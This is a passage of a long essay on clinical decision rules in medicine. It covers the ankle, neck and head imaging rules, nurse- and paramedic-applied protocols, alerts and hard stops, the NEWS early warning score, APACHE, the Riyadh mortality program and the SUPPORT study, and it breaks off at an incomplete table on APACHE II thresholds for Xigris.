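Low use of the rules isn't necessarily a failure, because doctors who trust their own judgment may be right. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023), the emergency physician Morgenstern argues that most rules have never been tested against the judgment of the doctors they are supposed to improve. He cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal, only 15 of which made that comparison. Judgment did better 29% of the time and the aid 10%, and most of the other results were tied or mixed. In the 2015 review comparing diagnostic rules with clinical judgment, no rule beat doctors on both sensitivity and specificity.

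This criticism also applies to the ankle rules. In a study of resident physicians that Morgenstern describes, the rules had a sensitivity of 89%, compared with 82% for the residents' judgment, and a specificity of 26%, compared with 68%. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 150 had fractures, the rules would lead to about 760 X-rays and miss 17 fractures, while the residents' judgment would lead to about 395 X-rays and miss 27 fractures. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, and in the study each approach missed one clinically significant fracture.

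Morgenstern also points out that researchers often build a rule by starting with the findings that experienced doctors consider important, then using statistics to discard most of them. Morgenstern doubts that such a rule can often beat the doctors, since it contains only a subset of their judgment. This underrates consistency, which gave formulas their advantage in the studies that Grove and Meehl collected. Syrowatka's physicians had more information than the rule uses, but they gave some weight to findings that predict nothing.

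Defenders of the ankle rules can also reply that the rules should be compared with the X-rays doctors actually order, not with their private judgment. Residents whose judgment would justify X-raying 40% of patients may still X-ray most of them, as doctors did before the Ottawa and Paris trials. Much of the rules' value came from getting doctors to act on a judgment they already held.

The reply holds only where doctors order far more tests than their judgment supports. Elsewhere a cautious rule can increase testing. Morgenstern gives the example of PECARN, a rule for deciding which children with head injuries need a CT scan. Where doctors had been scanning 21% of such children, the rate fell to 15% after PECARN came in. In an Italian study the rate went from 7.3% to 8.4%, a change that could be chance. The Canadian CT Head Rule's developers tested it in a randomised trial at 12 hospitals,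 introducing it at some of them with teaching and reminders. Scanning rose from 63% to 76% of patients at those hospitals and from 68% to 74% at the others, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Morgenstern concedes that the ankle rules are now probably so familiar that they have become part of doctors' judgment, which may therefore be at least as good as the rules. In Syrowatka's study, 39% of the physicians had learned of the rules in medical school. Such familiarity complicates surveys of use, because a doctor trained to press on the back edge of the fibula before ordering an X-ray may follow the rule without deferring to it, and may honestly tell a researcher that the decision was a matter of judgment.

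## Workflow: order forms, nurses and computers

A doctor who knows a rule can still forget it or decide not to use it when ordering a test. Some hospitals have therefore built rules into the work by changing the form that requests a scan, the duties of the nurse who sees the patient first, or the software that handles the order. These changes alter how much time and trouble it takes a clinician to follow a rule or override it. The best evidence on whether they work comes from two trials that Stiell's group ran in the early 2000s. The group used nearly the same order form in the same Canadian emergency departments for two different injuries, and the form worked for only one.

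### The same form for necks and heads

The Canadian C-Spine Rule is for alert patients who may have injured their necks. A patient needs imaging if she is 65 or older, has tingling in her arms or legs, or had a dangerous kind of accident. Otherwise the doctor checks for a sign of low risk, such as having walked since the accident, and then asks her to turn her head to each side. If she can, she needs no imaging. The Canadian CT Head Rule is for patients who blacked out, lost their memory or were disoriented after a blow to the head. Any one of seven criteria is a reason to scan. They include age, repeated vomiting and not being fully alert two hours after the injury.

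Each trial involved 12 emergency departments. The researchers paired departments with similar imaging rates and chose one of each pair at random to introduce the rule. Doctors in those departments agreed among themselves to follow the rule when ordering imaging, attended an hour of teaching and received pocket cards and posters. The radiology department processed an imaging request only if the doctor had completed a form, either ticking the rule's criteria or giving a reason for overriding it. Nobody told the doctors at the other six departments about the study.

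Stiell, Clement and colleagues, in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, reported the neck results in 2009, and the head results followed in 2010.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate with the rule, before and after | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging rate at control hospitals, before and after | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
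| Lowest rate that earlier research suggested was safe | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Imaging requests with a completed form | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Forms on which the doctor read the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Images ordered against a negative rule | 40 of 1,672 | 141 of 909 |

Neck imaging fell by 14.5 percentage points relative to the control hospitals. Head scanning rose by 6.6 points more than at the control hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The researchers found no missed important injuries in either trial.

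The neck result also lasted. After a year of filling in the form, doctors apparently no longer needed it. Stiell and colleagues withdrew it, along with the rest of the campaign, and kept collecting data for another 12 months without telling the hospitals. The imaging rate stayed at 53.1%, while at the control hospitals it rose to 61.7%.

### Why the form did not reduce head scans

One explanation is that there was little scanning left to cut. Hospitals that introduced the head rule were already scanning 62.8% of patients, and earlier research had suggested that the safe minimum was 62.4%. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, an Australian trial protocol (Bosch, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014), gives this explanation. Seven of the 12 departments had helped to develop or validate the head rule, so their doctors may already have been following it.

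A low starting point can explain why scanning didn't fall, but not why it rose by 13 points. The hospitals using the neck rule also finished below their supposed minimum, so it was not a firm limit.

Another explanation is that doctors could override the rule without consequences, as many of them told the researchers in interviews afterwards. The form was officially compulsory, but radiology technicians had to enforce it by turning back incomplete requests, and Stiell and colleagues admit that technicians were not always comfortable doing this. About one in seven neck requests and more than one in five head requests went through without a completed form.

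Stricter enforcement would have helped less than this suggests. Doctors ordered 141 head scans despite a negative result from the rule, about nine for every 100 patients at those hospitals. If the radiology departments had refused them all, the scanning rate would still have been about 67%, higher than before the trial. Another 257 scans had no completed form. If the same share of those went against the rule, refusing that share too would have lowered the rate to about 64%. Enforcement could have kept scanning roughly level while it rose elsewhere, but it could hardly have reduced it.

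The lack of consequences doesn't explain the difference between the two trials either. The neck form was just as easy to override, and doctors who overrode it rarely gave a reason, but they did so in 2% of completed forms, compared with 16% for the head rule. Misreading doesn't explain the difference, since doctors made errors on about 17% of the forms in both trials. A common error in both was recording a dangerous accident where there had been none, which makes the rule positive. Stiell and colleagues suspect that some of the errors on the neck form came from a wish to order the image anyway.

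A more promising explanation is that following the neck rule tended to save doctors trouble, while following the head rule could add to it. A patient with a possible neck injury often lies for hours in a rigid collar, strapped to a board, until someone has examined the images. A doctor who can rule out an injury by asking her to turn her head can take off the collar and free the bed. A doctor who decides against a head scan may have to keep the patient under observation, and can't finish applying the rule until two hours after the injury. Most medium-sized and large Canadian hospitals could do CT scans quickly by this period, and in a crowded department it seemed faster to scan patients and send them home.

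Results from the control hospitals give this explanation some support. Imaging rose there in both trials, so doctors faced general pressure to order more images of necks as well as heads, but only the neck rule gave them a quicker alternative. The stakes are probably not the main difference, because a missed neck fracture can paralyse a patient.

Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, looked for an explanation by interviewing only eight of the 150 doctors who had taken part. The eight came from four of the six hospitals, and three had led the project in their departments. Five mentioned easy access to CT, and five said that an anxious patient could influence them. One said that each head scan added an hour or two to the patient's stay, but another said that a scan got patients out faster. Seven thought the evidence for the rule was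 strong, so scepticism about it was probably not the obstacle.

All eight said reminders, especially the compulsory form, were the most useful part of the campaign, although scanning had risen at every hospital that used the form. They may have meant only that the form made them think of the rule, not that it made them defer to it. Five also said they used the rule to explain to patients or families why no scan was necessary. Curran and colleagues suspect that some doctors applied the rule after making up their minds.

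Interviews with eight people can suggest explanations but can't show which mattered most. The trial was also small, with only six pairs of hospitals. The scanning rate reached 94% at one hospital that introduced the rule, and it tripled from 22% at one control hospital. One or two unusual departments could have changed the size of the difference considerably, though probably not enough to make the rule a clear success.

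Morgenstern (2023) draws a harsher conclusion in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*. He regards the trial as a best case, because doctors knew that researchers were watching and had the rule in front of them whenever they ordered a scan. In ordinary practice, he argues, they also apply it to patients it was never meant for. An older woman who trips and bumps her head, without blacking out or becoming confused, is outside the rule's scope. If her doctor applies it anyway, she gets a scan because of her age alone. Morgenstern gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mistake is easy to make because doctors can read a rule designed to rule out scans as a list of reasons to order them.

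### Giving the rule to nurses

Hospitals can also change who applies the rule. A triage nurse usually sees a patient well before a doctor does, so an X-ray the nurse orders can be ready by the time the doctor arrives.

In *Effect of Triage Nurse Initiated Radiography Using the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, Lee, Filiatrault and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 146 patients with ankle injuries at a large Vancouver hospital either to the usual triage or to a nurse who applied the ankle rules and ordered an X-ray if the result was positive. Fifteen nurses took part. The median stay was 108 minutes for patients whose nurse applied the rules and 128 minutes for those who had the usual triage.

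The change saved time but did not reduce the number of X-rays. Nurses ordered X-rays for 61 of their 71 patients, and doctors later ordered them for eight of the other ten. The doctors did not know that a nurse had found those patients negative, so they were not overruling anyone. Nurses could order X-rays but had no way to stop doctors from ordering them. Lee and colleagues suspect that doctors also felt they had to justify a patient's long wait by ordering something. The trial made it easier for doctors to act on a positive result, but no easier to act on a negative one. The extra work fell on the nurses, and seven of the 13 who answered a survey thought their workload had increased.

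Even the saving in time depends on the department. Fan and Woolfrey (2006), in *The effect of triage-applied Ottawa Ankle Rules on the length of stay*, ran a similar trial in a Canadian urgent care centre where patients already stayed only about 80 minutes. The nurses' orders saved 6.7 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, *Effect of triage nurse led application of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (2020) reports a 41-minute shorter stay and fewer unnecessary X-rays.

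Nurses gained more authority with the neck rule, because hospitals let them act on a negative result. *A Multicenter Program to Implement the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme at Ontario teaching hospitals in which nurses trained in the rule and had to assess ten patients correctly to be certified. The doctors at each hospital then approved a medical directive, a standing order that allowed certified nurses to remove a patient's collar without asking a doctor.

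Before the programme, nurses removed no collars. Afterwards, the rule was negative for 47.8% of the 806 patients who arrived by ambulance with their necks immobilised, and nurses removed the collars from most of these, or 41.1% of the 806. None of those patients had an important injury. Nurses were uncomfortable applying the rule in only 1.3% of cases, though one of the nine hospitals had dropped out because of compliance problems.

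Patients whose collars the nurses removed left 3.4 hours after the nurse's assessment, compared with 4.6 hours for those who kept them on. That difference overstates the benefit, because the patients who kept their collars were at higher risk and needed more tests. The evidence of safety is also weaker than it looks, because very few of the 806 patients had an important injury that a nurse could have missed. The rise in removals, from none to 41.1%, is more convincing, even without a control group.

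Under the directive, a nurse who followed the rule could make a patient comfortable at once and had the doctors' written approval if something went wrong. The nurse could still leave the collar on, but an uncomfortable patient would then continue to occupy a bed in the acute area.

### Paramedics and the backboard

Paramedics had even less discretion than nurses. In the early 2000s, Ontario's protocol required them to put a collar on anyone with a possible neck injury and strap the person to a rigid backboard. The Ottawa Hospital's *Does this backboard look comfortable to you?* describes how a paramedic, Shannon Leduc, had to carry a man up the narrow stairs of a rooming house on a board tilted to fit, even though he could walk.

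From 2011 to 2015, Ottawa paramedics used a simplified version of the neck rule to decide which patients to immobilise. Charette, Wells and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule by paramedics*, followed 4,034 patients and found that paramedics avoided immobilising 63.7% of them and spent three minutes less at the scene with those patients. Only 11 patients had an important neck injury, and the paramedics identified ten, a sensitivity of 91% with a confidence interval from 58% to 100%. Flint (2024), in *EMS Cervical Spine Clearance*, reports that the missed injury was one among 2,669 patients whom paramedics judged not to need immobilisation. That patient came to no reported harm.

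The provincial health ministry then let Ottawa's paramedics keep using the rule. In 2017, it allowed paramedics across Ontario to transport most low-risk patients without a backboard, and The Ottawa Hospital says the ministry is planning a similar change for collars.

In this case the rule replaced a blanket protocol instead of a clinician's judgment, and it gave paramedics more say over their patients. The evidence for the old protocol was also weak. *Effect of prehospital cervical spine immobilization on mortality and neurological outcome* notes that a Cochrane review found no randomised trials of immobilising injured patients, and that recommendations have moved from immobilising everyone to selecting those who need it. Paramedics now have official backing to leave some patients unstrapped, which is less work and used to be against the rules.

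### Rules in the computer

Ordering software can check the form in place of a technician, who might be embarrassed to question a doctor. It can also make a rule easier to follow by showing it at the right moment and filling in patient information the hospital already has.

Health Imaging's *Community EDs cut needless trauma CT using Canadian rule* describes how 13 emergency departments in southern California reduced head scanning this way. The departments, which belong to Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, put the Canadian CT Head Rule into their electronic records, trained their doctors and had senior staff endorse the rule. In a study of 44,947 patients, avoidable head scans fell by 5.3% and doctors became better at identifying injuries.

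At an American trauma centre, software asked doctors about the patient and alerted them when a head scan was probably unnecessary. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the share of patients with mild head injuries who had a scan fell from 58% to 50%, while the share in national data did not change significantly (73% to 77%). Madden Yee's *'Pop-up' alert boosts appropriate pediatric CT use in the ED* describes a simple alert at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah that reduced unnecessary head scans in children.

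These results show that the head rule, or something like it, can reduce scanning under some conditions. But they are weaker evidence than the Canadian trial because nobody assigned the hospitals at random. *Decision support for computed tomography in the emergency department* finds the same weakness in most studies of such software. The Kaiser departments also combined the software with training and pressure from their leaders, so the software may have caused only part of the reduction.

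Many other tools have gone unused after hospitals put them in the computer. McGinn (2016), in *Putting Meaning into Meaningful Use*, draws on five years of building such tools and blames much of the failure on the work they create. The Pneumonia Severity Index, which helps doctors decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, needs more than 20 pieces of information. Attempts to build it into emergency care failed because doctors didn't use it. McGinn recommends software that starts the tool automatically, for example when a nurse enters "cough" as the patient's complaint. The software would then offer the matching prescriptions and write the notes, which can make following the rule faster than ignoring it.

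But doctors don't always defer to a rule that is convenient to use. McGinn describes a score for patients with chest pain that doctors looked at in 46% of eligible cases, but it changed only one decision, or 1%. A doctor who is worried about a patient's heart doesn't welcome a reason to send the patient home. McGinn contrasts the score with the ankle rules, which let doctors act on what they already believed.

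### Alerts that doctors dismiss, and orders the computer refuses

Doctors can usually dismiss an alert that interrupts them with one click, which is faster than reading it. If most alerts are irrelevant, dismissing them quickly is sensible, but the habit carries over to the few that matter. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Some of those overrides were correct, so the figures don't measure harm, but they do show that an alert has little authority when doctors see it many times a day. Hospitals later had the same problem with machine-learning alerts for sepsis.

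McGinn proposes making the software more selective, so that it interrupts only when the tool is likely to help. This conflicts with the caution that makes rules acceptable to doctors, because a cautious rule flags many patients and an alert for each one soon becomes a nuisance. The neck and head forms partly avoided this problem because they appeared only after a doctor had decided to order an image, and a negative result was a reason to do less.

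A hard stop goes further than an alert because the computer blocks the order, which turns advice into a condition. The Canadian form was at most a hard stop for paperwork, since a doctor who filled it in could have the scan whatever the result. A true hard stop makes overriding harder, perhaps by requiring a phone call to a colleague, and it takes the same effort whether the doctor is wrong or has found a case like Meehl's broken leg.

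Brian Strom and colleagues measured both effects in a randomised trial published in 2010. Doctors at two Philadelphia hospitals sometimes prescribed the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. For half of the clinicians, the computer blocked the second order, and they had to call a pharmacist to override it. These clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the block. But the block also delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

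### A score that summons a doctor

Unlike the rules for scans and X-rays, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) helps nurses on British wards decide when a patient is getting worse and who must come. The Royal College of Physicians introduced it in 2012 to replace various local scores, and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. NHS England then told acute hospitals and ambulance services to adopt the new version by March 2019, and it became the standard across the English health service.

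A nurse gives points for six measurements, including breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and alertness, and adds two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The total runs from 0 to 20. A score of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a doctor or another suitably trained clinician. A score of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

Small abnormalities can add up. For example, a patient might be alert and breathing ordinary air, with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). None of these readings alone would alarm many doctors, but they total 7 points, so the nurse should call the emergency team.

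A score lets a junior nurse who rings a senior doctor at three in the morning cite hospital policy instead of defending a personal impression, and the doctor then needs a reason not to come. Staying silent also becomes riskier for the nurse, because the score is on the chart if the patient dies. The score therefore sets the default for who sees the patient, while the doctor still decides on the treatment. Nurses may also call for help when they are worried about a patient with a low score, so they can easily override the score when doing so could save a life.

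NEWS predicts imminent death well. Gary Smith and colleagues tested it in 2013 on more than 35,000 medical admissions to a hospital in Portsmouth, and found a c-statistic of 0.89 for death within 24 hours, but only 0.72 for cardiac arrest. The evidence that such scores save lives is weaker, and comes mostly from comparing hospitals before and after they adopted one. McGinn lists a related tool, the Modified Early Warning Score, among widely used tools whose accuracy had not held up consistently in different settings.

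The largest early trial of the underlying idea was disappointing. In 2005, Ken Hillman and colleagues reported on 23 Australian hospitals, 12 of them chosen at random to set up emergency teams. Staff were to call the team when a patient had any one of several warning signs, such as a very fast pulse, or when they were seriously worried. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the other hospitals. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was almost the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the others.

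Staff at the hospitals with teams often didn't follow their own policy. They called the team for only 30% of the patients who showed a warning sign and later went to intensive care, so the trial can't settle whether prompt calls save lives.

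## APACHE: accurate predictions of death that did not change bedside decisions

Doctors and families in intensive care sometimes have to decide whether to continue treatment that could be prolonging death. Since the 1980s, they have had a score that predicts hospital deaths well, called APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation). Intensive care units around the world adopted it, but doctors rarely let it determine what they did for a particular patient. It gained its authority as a way to compare units.

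The American physician William Knaus began developing APACHE with colleagues in the 1970s. In an interview published with MDCalc's *APACHE II Score*, Knaus recalls that hospitals then classified patients by billing categories, which had little to do with how ill they were. The first version, published in 1981, used 34 measurements, and a computer needed from Friday evening to Monday morning to run its equations. For APACHE II, Knaus's group cut the measurements to 12, so the score fitted on one side of a sheet of paper. A research associate later found a copy taped to the wall of a hospital in Kuala Lumpur that had some oxygen but no mattresses.

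APACHE II, the shorter score, was no less accurate than the original. ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* gives c-statistics of 0.863 for APACHE II and 0.851 for the original, although the researchers calculated the 0.863 on the same patients they had used to build the score. Their paper, *APACHE II* (1985), covers 5,815 intensive care admissions at 13 hospitals.

### From measurements to a risk of death

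Staff record the worst value of each measurement in the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The further a value is from normal, the more points it adds to the score. Age can add as many as six points and severe chronic disease as many as five, so the total ranges from 0 to 71.

A hypothetical 68-year-old man has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He has had no surgery and has no severe chronic disease. The points for his score come from the table in Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*.

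| Measurement | Worst value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 39.4°C | 3 |
| Mean blood pressure | 62 mm Hg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 128 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 30 a minute | 1 |
| Oxygen in arterial blood | 64 mm Hg | 1 |
| Acidity of arterial blood (pH) | 7.28 | 2 |
| Sodium | 138 mmol/L | 0 |
| Potassium | 4.2 mmol/L | 0 |
| Creatinine, a sign of kidney function | 1.7 mg/dL | 2 |
| Haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood | 35% | 0 |
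| White blood cells | 22,000 per mm³ | 2 |
| Glasgow coma scale (15 is fully alert) | 11 | 4 |
| Age | 68 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **24** |

An equation then converts the total into R, the risk of dying in hospital:

ln(R ÷ (1 − R)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × points + 0.603 (after emergency surgery only) + diagnosis weight

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of death, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.16. CCMDB's *APACHE II DX categories*, a list from a Canadian hospital database, gives sepsis a weight of 0.113. The right side is then −3.517 + 3.504 + 0.113 = 0.100, so R is 52%.

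The diagnosis greatly affects the predicted risk of death. A drug overdose has a weight of −3.353, so a patient with the same 24 points after an overdose has a risk of only 3%. Doctors sometimes find it hard to choose a single diagnosis, especially when several organs are failing, and choosing the wrong one makes the prediction inaccurate.

### How the third version became a trade secret

*The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) drew on 17,440 admissions at 40 American hospitals. The new version used more measurements and 78 diagnostic categories, and could also predict how long a patient would stay. But its developers sold it and kept the weights in its equations secret. George Thibault, a physician at a veterans' hospital, objected that the secrecy made the score a "black box" for the doctors and families who were supposed to rely on it.

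Keegan, Gajic and Afessa say in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit* that APACHE III was not widely used because it was proprietary. APACHE IV, published in 2006, is free to use and has a c-statistic of 0.88, but it has 116 admission categories and may need special software. Knaus says APACHE IV is still used far less than APACHE II. Berry's *Critical Care Scoring Systems*, a reference page revised in 2025, still lists APACHE II among the most common scores.

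APACHE II, the version that anyone could copy, therefore outlasted its successors. Its equation reflects how patients fared between 1979 and 1982, and treatment has improved since then, so it tends to predict too many deaths. It may still rank patients well. Knaus now advises users to keep the score and pair it with outcomes from recent patients.

### A computer program that predicted death

A 52% risk of death, even if exactly right, gives the hypothetical patient's doctors no reason to stop treating him. In *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, Thibault (1997) pointed out that a model can correctly predict 50 deaths among 100 patients without identifying which 50 will die. Doctors would want a nearly certain prediction of death before stopping treatment. Few patients have risks that high, so researchers have little data for checking the predictions that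 matter most.

Doctors at a military hospital in Riyadh tried to reach that certainty by following the score over time. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, describe a program that took each patient's APACHE II score every day and raised it by 2% to 10% if organs had failed. The program predicted death in any of three situations:

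- The adjusted score passed 35.
- It was between 31 and 35 on the first day and did not fall by more than 2.5 points on the second.
- It rose by more than 2.5 points in a day, to above 27.

The program made no prediction for the other patients. Chang and colleagues set these thresholds using 100 patients and tested them on another 210, without letting the results influence treatment. It identified 37 of the 72 patients who died and made no false prediction of death. A single score on the first day would have identified only seven.

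*Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) reports a larger validation, in which the program predicted 109 of 290 deaths among 831 patients, again with no false positives. In *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (1989), doctors and nurses had false-positive rates between 7.7% and 16.7%, while the program had no false positives.

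Even with no errors in 109 predictions, the true error rate could plausibly be nearly 3%. This estimate comes from a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, which says that if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. In 1988, Chang and colleagues used the rule to put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%, which is 3 divided by all 210 patients. But a family told that the program predicts death needs to know the error rate among the 37 patients with that prediction, which by the same rule could have been as high as 8%.

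Other hospitals soon found errors.

| Series | Patients | Predicted to die | Survivors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, 1988 | 210 | 37 | 0 |
| Larger validation, reported in 1994 | 831 | 109 | 0 |
| Wales, 1992 | 1,155 | about 34 | 3 (about 9%) |
| Guy's Hospital, London, 1994 | 3,600 | 137 | 6 (4%) |
| Glasgow, 1995 | 617 | 119 | 24 (20%) |

Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992) reported the Welsh results in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*. They suspected that a change in the unit's antibiotic policy might explain the three false predictions. If so, better treatment can make a reliable prediction wrong. They would not recommend such a program for general use without a careful explanation of its dangers.

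The program's specificity in Wales was 99.8%, which means it wrongly predicted death for 0.2% of survivors. Because most patients in intensive care survive, even that small share can make up a noticeable part of the predictions of death. At Guy's, where specificity was also 99.8%, the program was wrong about six of roughly 3,000 survivors, and those six were one in 23 of its predictions of death. Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh-Intensive-Care-Program Mortality Prediction Algorithm*, found that 24 Glasgow patients whom the program had predicted would die recovered enough to go home, and they ruled out using it in decisions about patients.

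Researchers could count these errors only because doctors kept treating the patients. If doctors had stopped treatment when the program predicted death, nearly all of these patients would have died, and its predictions would have looked correct.

The possible savings were also modest. At Guy's, the patients whose deaths the program predicted accounted for 16.7% of intensive care spending, but much of that was spent before the prediction. Chang and Bihari estimated that stopping treatment on the day of the prediction would have saved £745,213, or about 8% of the unit's spending. *Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care* (Atkinson, 1994) reported that this would have meant losing one in 20 of these patients, who would have survived with continued care. Four of the six survivors at Guy's were still alive at the time of that report, with a good quality of life.

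In August 1994 the program reached the newspapers after David Bihari, a consultant in the unit at Guy's, said that budget cuts would force him to use it in clinical decisions. The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed* reports that the hospital trust said he had no authority to do so. A letter defending the unit's work, The Independent's *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, argued that doctors and families would still decide, using the program as one source of information. Another letter-writer, in The Independent's *Computerised predictions of mortality*, thought Bihari might have wanted mainly to draw attention to the cuts.

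Coakley (1994), an intensive care consultant, agreed in *Human side to death computer* that doctors often have to stop hopeless treatment and that results from similar past patients could help them. But he thought no computer could replace years of experience with very ill patients. Nobody in this dispute publicly defended letting the program decide alone. Even when it was meant only to advise doctors, people suspected that a hospital short of money would use it to spend less on dying patients.

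### SUPPORT: better information, the same care

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), a much larger American study, tested a gentler approach. It gave doctors survival estimates and left every decision to them. The patients were adults with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals, and about half of them died within six months.

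SUPPORT used its own model, a close relative of APACHE with Knaus as lead author. It combined 11 physiological measurements with age, diagnosis, cancer, alertness and time already spent in hospital. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports a c-statistic of 0.78 in new patients, which did not change when APACHE III's physiology score replaced the model's own. Doctors' estimates discriminated equally well, and combining them with the model's predictions raised the c-statistic to 0.82.

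The first phase of the study recorded ordinary care for 4,301 patients and found much to improve. Only 47% of doctors knew when a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders in the last two days of the patient's life. For half of the conscious patients who died in hospital, families reported moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

Connors, Dawson and colleagues described the second phase, a trial with 4,804 patients, in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They randomised groups of doctors by specialty. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's chance of survival for every day up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation and the likely level of disability after two months. A trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, family and doctor about the prognosis and the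 patient's wishes.

None of the five target outcomes improved. Doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate at about the same rate and time as before. They knew little more about their patients' wishes, and the small gain could have been due to chance. Patients spent as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. They had no less pain and used no fewer hospital resources. Even discussions about resuscitation were hardly more common, with 40% of patients in the intervention group having one with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

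*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, 2000) sorted critics' explanations for the failure into 11 groups and examined ten. Some critics thought that doctors had ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite or came too late, or that it presented the estimates badly. Others thought that the hospitals had not carried it out as designed, or that ordinary care had little wrong with it. Lynn and colleagues, several of whom had run SUPPORT, considered some of these criticisms important but none sufficient to explain the failure. They rebutted the last two criticisms with evidence from the study that doctors and patients had received the information and counselling as planned, and that ordinary care had serious problems, which the first phase had documented.

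The eleventh explanation was that SUPPORT had the wrong aim, because it tried to improve care one decision at a time. In *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) suggested that hospital routines and social expectations shape what happens to dying patients more than individual choices do, and that changing routines or payment might achieve more. This was a plausible inference from SUPPORT's failure, but SUPPORT had not tested it, so it still needed its own evidence.

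A simpler explanation is that doctors learned little from the estimates, because their own predictions were as good as the model's on average. Patients had much more to learn. Zhong and Lynn say in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* that SUPPORT's cancer patients generally overestimated their survival, and that those who acknowledged a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care.

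But informing the family may not be enough either. I.M. Matters (2019) reports a trial of a decision aid for people making decisions for 277 very ill patients. The aid helped them understand what the doctors expected and left them less conflicted, but it did not change their decisions. Among those who had used it, the median estimate of the patient's chance of surviving a year was still 86%, compared with 56% from a validated model.

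Like the first version of the Dutch model for nausea after surgery, SUPPORT's estimates also came without a recommended action, so a doctor could continue treatment without giving a reason. *Hippocrates in the ICU* observes that clinicians rarely calculate an APACHE score before discussing the end of life with a family.

### Comparing hospitals

Hospitals can be compared without knowing which patients will die. If 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk, about 200 should die, and chance will usually shift that number by no more than 25 either way. Statisticians divide a unit's actual deaths by the sum of its patients' predicted risks to get the standardised mortality ratio. A unit with 125 actual deaths and 100 predicted deaths has a ratio of 1.25.

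Zimmerman, Draper and Wagner write in *Comparing ICU Populations* that the first APACHE equation, built on 613 patients at George Washington University Hospital, closely predicted the number of deaths among 795 patients at five other hospitals. Researchers and hospitals widely adopted the method because crude death rates make hospitals that accept the sickest patients look unfairly bad.

But a high ratio doesn't prove that care is bad. Zimmerman and colleagues list studies using APACHE III with ratios from 0.90 in Cleveland to 1.25 in 17 British units and 1.67 in ten Brazilian ones. Care did differ, since the Brazilian units lacked equipment, beds and trained nurses, but hospitals also differed in which patients they admitted and how long those patients had waited for a bed. *The explained variance and discriminant accuracy of APACHE* (2018) adds that predictors chosen for a general mix of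 patients may not adjust fairly for a particular group, such as people with strokes or injuries.

Hospitals can also lower the ratio without preventing any deaths. In Cleveland, employers, doctors and hospitals set up a programme that compared local hospitals using APACHE III. Zimmerman and colleagues say early discharge to nursing facilities helped lower the ratio there. A patient who dies in a nursing home a week later doesn't count as a hospital death. Keegan and colleagues cite a recommendation to count deaths within 30 days instead, wherever they occur.

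Doctors objected to such comparisons too. At an international course that Zimmerman and colleagues describe, intensive care doctors from the host country learned that 21.2% of their patients had died, against a predicted 19.6%. They questioned the equation and the comparison between countries, and they worried that the health funding officials in the room would not recognise its limitations.

Their objections did not stop the scores from becoming routine. Deranged Physiology's *Illness severity scoring systems*, written for doctors in training, explains that junior staff fill in APACHE forms partly because the unit needs the forms to keep its training accreditation. A unit that refuses risks that accreditation, and filling in the form does not reduce a doctor's control over any patient's care. It is less certain whether the comparisons improve care. Keegan and colleagues found little research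 on how the scores affect clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes.

### A score of 25 as the condition for a drug

In one case, APACHE II did gain authority over individual treatment. American regulators approved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, in 2001 after a trial of 1,690 patients. The drug's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* restricted it to adults at high risk of death, "e.g., as determined by APACHE II score ≥25".

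The threshold came from this comparison within the trial:

| APACHE II score | Deaths with Xigris | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
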